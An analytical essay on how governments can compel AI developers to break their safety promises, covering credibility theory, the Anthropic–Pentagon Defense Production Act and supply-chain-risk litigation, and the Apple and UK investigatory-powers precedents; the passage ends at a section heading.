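# State compulsion over AI developers and the credibility of international safety commitments

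## What developers promise, and who can override them

An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains advanced AI models. The leading developers have published promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, refuse certain uses, protect what users type in, and tell governments when something goes wrong. Foreign governments and rival companies base their plans on these promises because few binding international rules cover this work.

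Every developer also has a host state, meaning the state with legal power over the company or its data centres. The host state can compel a developer to break the developer's own policy, either by ordering it to or by threatening it with legal or commercial penalties until it does. This compulsion is sometimes secret. A foreign ministry reading a developer's safety policy therefore has to ask whether the company means it and whether the company will be free to keep it.

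Six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the text stayed open to others. The list the Dutch government posted a day later, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but neither includes the United States, their host state, which could override their promises.

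The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms that shut down model operations "within their control". All signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. No clause covers a national authority ordering a developer to drop a safeguard. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text is too weak, but stronger terms would still not have bound the US government.

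### Three kinds of promise

In a conduct promise, a developer commits to do something, such as test a model before release, pause training if safeguards fall behind, or forbid some uses in its usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do. The public relies on the tests and the use restrictions, especially people a customer might otherwise use the model against. Rival developers care more about the pauses, since a company has little reason to slow down if it expects everyone else to keep racing.

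Information limits are promises not to collect, keep, use or hand over something, such as users' conversations or the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Customers rely on information limits to protect their data. A foreign government may rely on them for the same reason if its officials use the model, and also to keep the weights from another country's military.

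In a disclosure promise, a developer agrees to share a model for testing, or an incident report, with an outside body. The audience for these promises is mainly foreign governments and rival developers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists two American examples, the voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House and their partnerships with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The Paris signatories committed in general terms to sharing information, but said only that they "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements for serious incidents.

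Developers have a poor record of keeping promises about their own conduct, even without state compulsion. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from the third version of the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). A board member wrote that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive cited competition as one reason.

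The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. All four companies had earlier banned military applications and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Five kinds of demand

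State demands on developers sort into five.

| Demand | What the state wants | Promise most at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply | The model, on the state's own terms | Forbidden uses |
| Alter | A changed product, for example one without its refusals | Safeguards, information limits |
| Disclose | User data, weights or technical secrets | Information limits |
| Withhold | No access for certain customers or countries | Disclosure to foreign bodies |
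| Stay silent | No word about the demand itself | Disclosure, plus the visibility of every other breach |

A government's demand that a developer supply a model can become a demand that it alter one. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading lab, imagines how this could happen. In this scenario, a government first gets an existing model with the contract limits lifted. Within months that model is out of date, so the government asks for the newest one. The newest model refuses some military tasks because training has built those refusals into its weights, so the government asks for a retrained version. The Pentagon's 2026 demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, which the company refused, corresponds to the first step.

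An order to withhold can be a safety measure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, on national security grounds. But whatever the motive, a foreign testing institute would lose any access the developer had promised it. An order to stay silent, or gag order, is a legal ban on revealing that a demand has arrived. It does little harm by itself, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether any of the other four orders has been issued.

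### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep even when keeping it becomes hard. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic for bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't be convinced if the buyer just announces that they won't pay more. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, the seller can see that paying more would leave the buyer worse off than not buying the house.

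Companies give up freedom in this way whenever they accept that others can take them to court. As Schelling put it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". He also noticed that the seller in the house example can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A host state is in the seller's position and has more than money to use, so a contract that binds a developer helps only if the state cannot also pressure the other party to the contract.

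Without such a contract, a developer can stake its reputation. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show they are serious. They can tie their hands, by creating an audience that will punish them if they later back down, or they can sink costs, by paying up front, as when a state mobilises troops. A developer ties its hands by publishing a safety policy and sinks costs by hiring a large safety team. Because the money is gone whatever the company later decides, the hiring is better evidence of what the company wants now than of what it will do under pressure.

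A government order weakens the reputational pressure that holds a developer to its safety promises. Customers and staff will probably punish a company less for dropping a safeguard under compulsion than for dropping it freely. Schelling also argued that staking one's reputation on a position works only when both the original position and the final outcome are public, and a gag order hides the outcome.

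All this assumes that the developer decides whether to keep its promises, which is not true of a developer under state compulsion. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a paper about English kings, is a better guide to that situation. North and Weingast asked why anyone would lend to a ruler who can simply keep the money. They argued that a ruler can either build a record of responsible behaviour or be bound by rules that leave no room for breaking agreements, and they had very seldom seen rulers do the former. The early Stuart kings took "forced loans" under threat. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

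On their account, reputation fails to restrain rulers in war because a ruler who may not survive cares little about next year's credit. It also failed if a ruler found a second source of money, as when Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Both failures carry over to AI. A government in a military crisis will give less weight to the damage an order does to its companies' reputation abroad, and a government with several capable labs to choose from risks less by forcing one of them to break its promises.

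After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold. North and Weingast took this as proof that lenders now believed the government's promises. Other economic historians doubt it. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the following decades, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) covers further objections, including that the most important reforms came gradually and before 1688, but defends the idea of a watershed based on a different set of reforms. If the doubters are right about interest rates, a legislature that bound its executive on AI might wait a long time before foreigners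 fully trusted the country's commitments.

Host states may also not want to bind themselves. Reiter (2025) uses mostly Cold War crises in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* to argue that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and make flexible commitments instead. By the same reasoning, a government would be slow to give up power over its own AI developers, and would want a way out of any agreement it did sign.

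The remaining factor is what the developer itself is able to do. Schelling mentions trucks that carried the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". A robber gains nothing by threatening that driver, but a driver who has the key and refuses to use it may change his mind. Schelling makes the same point about an island. Two countries that want to agree not to use it for military purposes may have to make it useless.

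Some of developers' promises depend on their willingness to resist the state, and others on their inability to comply. A promise not to hand over users' conversations depends on the company's nerve and its lawyers, and a bigger penalty can overcome it. A company that truly never stored the conversations can be made to comply only if the state can also force it to build the missing ability, which is why orders to alter a product are so important. The scenario in jhallard assumes that a determined government can always change the rules, but that researchers then leave, work slows, and the state ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind.

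### How long a promise lasts

Some arithmetic helps in comparing promises. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let p be the chance in any year that the host state issues an order against the promise, and c the chance that the order succeeds. The promise gets through one year with probability 1 − pc, and through T years with probability

k = (1 − pc)^T

If p = 5% and T = 5, k depends on how firmly the developer is bound. A developer that merely says it will not comply might have a c of 90%, which makes k 79%. One that mostly cannot comply might have a c of 30%, which makes k 93%.

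Suppose a party that relies on the promise gains B if it holds, which happens with probability k, and loses L if it fails. On average the party comes out ahead when kB is greater than (1 − k)L, that is, when L/B is below k/(1 − k). That threshold is about 3.9 when c is 90% (k is 79%) and 12.7 when c is 30% (k is 93%). The difference is large enough that a ministry that stands to lose six times what it could gain should rely on the "cannot" promise but not on the "will not" promise.

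Developers may also drop a promise without being compelled, as happened with the pause pledges. If the chance of this is 5% each year, the thresholds fall to about 1.6 and 2.5. A technical barrier against the state helps much less if the company can still change its mind, unless the barrier also stops the company.

The formula holds only if the chance of an order is the same each year and independent of other years. Real orders probably cluster, because a war raises p for every developer in a country at once and one successful order makes the next easier. Suppose three labs in the same host state each make the same promise, with k at 79%. If orders reached the labs independently, the chance of all three promises failing would be less than 1%. If one order would reach all three, that chance is 21%. Relying on several labs in one country therefore gives far less protection than it seems to.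 Breaches are also likely to hurt a foreign government most in the years with the most orders, which a fixed L does not account for.

Secrecy increases the loss L. A party that learns of a breach at once can switch supplier, stop sharing its own information or strengthen its defences. If a gag order hides the breach, the party keeps relying on the promise and its losses grow until something leaks. If the loss is twice B for a public breach and five times B for a secret one, the 79% promise is worth relying on only if breaches are public. Secrecy probably raises c too, since a company has less reason to fight if it can give in without its customers finding out.

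### When compulsion keeps a promise

The state's power to compel developers can also hold them to their promises. Competition weakened the voluntary pause pledges, but a law that covers every competitor removes that excuse. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices correspond to the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI 2026), and kept a separate framework for practices that go beyond the law. It can revise those additional practices whenever it likes, but dropping a practice the law requires would expose it to government enforcement.

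Of the listed commitments, a pause most needs state compulsion. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on identical and verifiable terms. No company can deliver that, because it cannot stop its rivals. Governments might be able to, using the same powers that make developers' other promises unreliable, namely orders to withhold a model or to disclose training records to an inspector. If the American government had no power to halt a training run at Anthropic or OpenAI, it could offer China only the companies' word in such an agreement.

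## Orders to supply a model on the government's terms

A government can usually buy an AI model for its armed forces, but it may turn to compulsion when the developer will sell only on conditions the government rejects. The strongest American law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which wanted to keep two restrictions in its contract. He never issued the order, and instead excluded the company from defence work under two procurement laws against sabotage. Two courts have since reached opposite results.

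### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act's powers of compulsion are in Title I, and the mildest is the priority order. An official gives an order a rating, and the supplier must fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. An AI developer would have to serve the Pentagon first, but with the same service it sells to everyone else. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power the Act's workhorse and explains that it is well established and that the military uses it regularly, including for software.

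The president can also require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract, even if it doesn't want the military as a customer. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and Presidents Trump and Biden each relied on it during the coronavirus pandemic to control where vaccines and medical goods went. Presidents have otherwise rarely used the allocation power since Korea, so its limits are largely untested.

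Under the Commerce Department's rules (15 C.F.R. § 700.13), a supplier must reject a rated order it can't fill by the delivery date. It may also reject one if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years. The own-use ground could cover a model that a lab has only run internally. But the Commerce Department can override all of these optional grounds, so they protect a developer better against an overreaching procurement officer than against a president.

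Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. Charlie Bullock, whose analysis Rozenshtein cites, expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. But the developer could hand over a copy of the weights in that time, and it would be hard to check that the government had obeyed an order to return them.

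Section 707 of the Act also shields a company from damages if complying with an order makes it break other obligations. Schelling argued that a company can make a believable promise because others can sue it, so this shield could make a company's contracts less credible to foreign customers. If a DPA order forced a developer to break its contract with a foreign ministry, the ministry would probably have no claim in an American court.

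The government had used the Act on AI before, in a much weaker form. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to require developers to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers still decided who could use their models and for what. President Trump has since rescinded the order. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all, but it settles little about Title I. He also points out that Republicans had called the reporting rules overreach.

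The Act expires unless Congress renews it. In February, Rozenshtein gave the expiry date as September 2026, but by 18 September Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, gave it as December. The Act was still in force on 8 October, when the administration announced up to $150 million in grants under Title III, its funding power (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). If the December date is right, the Title I powers will last into 2027 only if Congress extends them again. A permanent lapse would be surprising, because administrations of both parties have come to treat the Act as a general-purpose economic tool, which Grabow (2026) complains about in *The Defense Production Act*.

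### Is a model without its usage policy the same product?

The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, without some of the limits in its usage policy. Whether Title I covers that demand depends on whether Claude without those limits is the product Anthropic already sells or a new one.

The government's reading is that an unrestricted Claude is the same product, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms of sale differ. The allocation power lets the president set conditions, and a company loses the right to insist on its regular terms of sale if the Commerce Department says so. Anthropic's likely reading is that the restrictions are part of the commercial service and that the government would be ordering something the company doesn't make, since it offers an unrestricted Claude to nobody. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed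 Forces, notes that federal agencies have claimed the power to order products a company doesn't make, but he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also makes courts wary of reading vast powers into vague statutes.

Bullock says neither argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favours the government. On balance, facts that later came out in court support Rozenshtein. Anthropic had already given the Pentagon a looser usage policy than its commercial customers had, which makes the policy look like a negotiable term. In Anthropic's favour, even the looser policy had always contained the two disputed limits, so the company had never sold the military a version without them. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like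 a new product.

### The ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed evidence. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody at the Pentagon called those clauses a security risk.

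In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI.

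On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats rest on contradictory premises, because a supplier can hardly be both a danger to military systems and indispensable to them.

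Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Both men still expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

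The formal designations, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the Pentagon's systems within 180 days.

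### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under it has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March.

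In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Lin held that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also held that the government had denied the company a prior hearing and that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which in any case does not let the government bar contractors from all business with a supplier. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

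The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a security risk covered by the Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

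The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech caused its punishment, which a company claiming retaliation has to show. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, that the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million contract, and that it acted against the company only after Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin had reasoned a month earlier that the contract limits were just as old and had troubled the Pentagon just as little until the dispute became public. The punishments then came one day after Amodei's statement, in posts that attacked the company's "rhetoric" and ideology.

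Both accounts are consistent with the timeline. Lin's better explains why the penalties went so far beyond ending a contract and why Michael was still negotiating after he had called the company hostile, while Katsas's better explains why years of advocacy had no consequences. The D.C. Circuit's account may be more worrying for other developers, because it means a company can criticise the Pentagon freely but can lose all its defence work if it insists on a contract term.

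The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to reach the First Amendment question. At the hearing in May, she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier also disputes the statute's scope, objecting that the majority took key parts of its reading from a dictionary although Congress's own words describe other threats.

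On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the petition's supporters (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands, although Lin has set aside the one under § 3252.

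### A limit that existed only on paper

The California district court also found that the limits on Pentagon use were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them and the tool could not block anything. Once the Pentagon or its contractor had a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down.

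For two years, the public's assurance that the military wasn't using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honour a contract. Anthropic would probably not have noticed a breach. It could promise never to agree to such uses, and it kept that promise despite serious consequences, but it could not promise that they would not happen. The surveillance clause also covered only Americans. The same policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, so it gave a foreign government little assurance even when everybody complied.

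Michael had warned in his memo of the opposite danger, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. The evidence contradicted this. A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can replace one only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. In court the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery. That is possible in principle, since training shapes what a model will refuse, but Lin noted that the same fear would have existed if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, and it applies to every developer.

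Although the evidence was weak, the worry that a vendor could disable or alter the AI that the military uses became general policy in June 2026, through a clause in a presidential national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Commanders have good reason to want such a clause, because nobody should go into battle with a system that its maker can switch off. On Lin's findings, Anthropic would have satisfied it, since the company had no control over its deployed models.

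However, the clause rules out the best way to make a usage limit credible. A developer that kept a technical check on how the military used its model, such as software that refused to run for a prohibited purpose until the company approved, would have the ability that the clause is meant to exclude. Such a check would have helped the developer resist a DPA order, because removing it would change the product as well as the contract. Military customers will therefore tend to buy from developers whose limits are only contractual, which are the easiest limits to override.

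### How a threat works without an order

No court has ruled on whether the DPA applies to usage policies, because Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic. The threat can still have an effect. Baker has written that the availability of a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well, without any known order.

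Suppose a company gives in to the government when its expected loss from refusing is greater than the value it places on keeping its promise. The government can increase that loss without clear legal authority, because the damage starts before a judge rules. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the announcements. In that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its government work.

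F can also be much larger than the contract in dispute. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Most of the lost revenue would have come from private companies that feared losing their own defence work. A developer that could easily do without the Pentagon's business might still be unable to withstand losing every customer that wants defence work.

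Legal uncertainty helps the side that makes the threat. If the DPA clearly did not cover usage policies, q would be close to zero for that threat, and if it clearly did, the government could simply issue an order. As things stand, a company's lawyers can't promise it would win. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. In its petition, Anthropic makes a similar point about punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

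Counting formal orders will therefore underestimate the yearly chance of compulsion. The details of this dispute are public because Anthropic refused and then sued. If a company gives in during a private meeting, outsiders may never see the changed contract or learn of the threat. The threat failed against Anthropic, so the pressure has limits, but Anthropic had an unusually high V because it had staked its public identity on these restrictions. A smaller developer, or one with a less public position, would have less to lose by agreeing.

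### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth's argument was about democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces within the law, but they don't elect a company's chief executive. A company that forbids a lawful use therefore takes over part of the president's decision. Company limits also aren't stable, as the developers' reversals on military use showed. An administration could reasonably say that such limits are no substitute for law.

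Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a practical version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, officers might have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation.

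Amodei conceded the main premise, that the Pentagon and not private companies makes military decisions. But he argued that declining to sell a product for two purposes leaves the government free to pursue both with another company's product, and he repeatedly offered to help it change supplier. Hegseth himself said he had plenty of other vendors. On those facts, "veto" is an exaggeration. The word would be fair, and the democratic argument much stronger, if one developer were far ahead of the rest or if all of them refused the same uses together.

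The restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance also need separate treatment. The weapons restriction was partly a claim about the model's reliability, which the Pentagon could answer by running its own tests and accepting the risk. The government's accountability to voters is a weaker answer to the surveillance restriction, because voters are the people under surveillance and can't vote out a government over a programme they don't know exists. Limiting the government to "lawful" uses also gives them little protection if, as Amodei argued, the law on surveillance is older than the technology.

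Rozenshtein accepts the democratic premise but argues that Congress, which is also elected, should write the rules for military AI instead of leaving a cabinet secretary and a company to fight over them. He thinks that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen. That seems right, though Congress also created the broad powers that Hegseth threatened to use.

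The democratic argument supports an open DPA order better than it supports what the government did. Congress passed the DPA so that presidents could make unwilling companies supply the military, and an order under it would be a formal act that a court could review. A law against sabotage is a poor fit for a company that nobody has shown to have committed sabotage, and a ban on the company's unrelated business has nothing to do with who commands the armed forces. Foreign governments have no vote in the matter, and they lose a restriction they relied on whether American voters override it or a single official removes it with a threat.

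### The nearest powers in China and Europe

China's closest equivalent to Title I is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Once the state has declared a mobilisation, officials can requisition civilian resources and have companies switch to military production, and organisations have a legal duty to comply. The state rarely needs these powers, because it decides which generative AI services may open to the public, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to support intelligence work. There is no known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's lawsuits. Developers may resist privately, but outsiders have no court records from which to estimate how often they do or whether they succeed.

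The European Union's own power is weaker. Under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritise orders for crisis goods during a declared emergency, but a company may decline. National security remains with the member states, and some have much stronger laws. In France, home of the developer Mistral, a 2023 law lets the government requisition, by a decree of the Council of Ministers, any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a threat to the life of the nation, even if that threat is only "foreseeable". In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that allow them to requisition property, though these lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. If a developer moved from California to Paris to escape the DPA, the French government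 could still requisition its model.

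## Orders to change a product or build in access

Hegseth wanted a model that Anthropic already sold, without two of its contract terms. Other officials have demanded that companies build new products less secure than the ones they sold. No court has published a ruling on an order to retrain an AI model. The closest precedents involve Apple, which fought orders to build less secure products in the United States and is still fighting one in Britain.

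### Two iPhones and the All Writs Act

The US cases depended on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders to help them do their work, as long as the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts mostly use it to fill gaps, such as making a third party help carry out a search warrant. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court held that a judge could make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from a suspect's line. But a court can't use the Act where another statute already covers the issue, or where the order would be too burdensome, as the news site Motherboard explained in its report on the Apple dispute.

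In 2014 drug agents seized an iPhone from Jun Feng, a suspect in New York, and a year later found that they couldn't get past its passcode. Apple had agreed to unlock phones for investigators at least 70 times before. It offered to do so again if a court ordered it to, and supplied technical wording for the order. The magistrate judge, James Orenstein, declined to rule until he had heard from Apple, then asked the company whether the All Writs Act authorised such an order, a question Apple had not raised. By February 2016 Apple was objecting to every new order it received, and a dozen cases were pending.

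In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request to make Apple assist it. Prosecutors had read the All Writs Act as allowing any order that no law forbids. He rejected this reading because Congress had considered legislation that would achieve the same result and had not adopted it. He also found that, even if the Act applied, none of the three factors from earlier cases justified making Apple assist against its will. Those factors were how close the company was to the crime, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the government needed the help.

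Orenstein's doubts that the government needed Apple's help soon looked justified. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, the government appealed, but told the court on 22 April 2016 that someone had supplied the passcode, and a higher judge dismissed the application as moot. Orenstein's opinion therefore stands, but it doesn't bind any other court.

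The San Bernardino case involved a much more demanding order. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in the Californian city, and the FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone. On 16 February 2016 another magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong passcodes, remove the delays between guesses, and let agents enter guesses electronically. iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, so the FBI couldn't do this alone. Pym issued the order before hearing from Apple, but gave the company a few days to object. In their application, which HackerNoon reposted, prosecutors wrote that they knew of no case in which a court had refused an order needed to carry out a search warrant. Orenstein issued his refusal 13 days after Pym's order.

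Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, a small burden for a company of its size. It objected mainly to the precedent, because other prosecutors and foreign governments would ask for the same tool. It also argued that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment's ban on compelled speech. No court decided either point. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and asked Pym to withdraw the order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's technical units had communicated poorly, and that one of them had a contractor who was already close to a solution.

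### Britain's technical capability notices

Britain has the kind of statute that Orenstein found missing in America. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to build or keep the ability to help with warrants. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* expressly allows notices about the security of a company's services and the removal of encryption it has applied. The Home Secretary can also give a notice to a foreign company and require it to act outside Britain.

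*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list what a notice can require. A company may have to begin intercepting a target's messages within one working day and remove its own encryption "where reasonably practicable". It may also have to tell the government about new services it is developing, and be able to intercept the messages of one in 10,000 of its British users at the same time. For a service with 30 million British users, that would be 3,000 people.

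The Home Secretary must first consult the company, consider cost and technical feasibility, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the notice. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which mainly means checking that the Home Secretary's decision was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding the matter afresh. Notices lapse after two years unless the Home Secretary renews them with a commissioner's approval, and the state must pay part of the company's costs. The company must comply and may not reveal the notice's existence without permission.

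A company that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary, who must consult technical advisers and a commissioner before confirming it. The company doesn't have to comply in the meantime, but it may not make any change that would reduce its ability to assist with warrants. The government argues that a company shouldn't be able to remove existing lawful access while officials consider its objection. A separate power lets the Home Secretary require some companies to give advance notice of planned changes. The trade association techUK warned that the freeze and the notice requirement together could amount to an indefinite veto over new features, in Britain and elsewhere.

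For AI developers, the freeze may matter more than the power to order new software. Once a company has received a notice, British law can stop it from giving up its ability to read users' data, the step that would most strengthen its privacy promise.

### The notice to Apple

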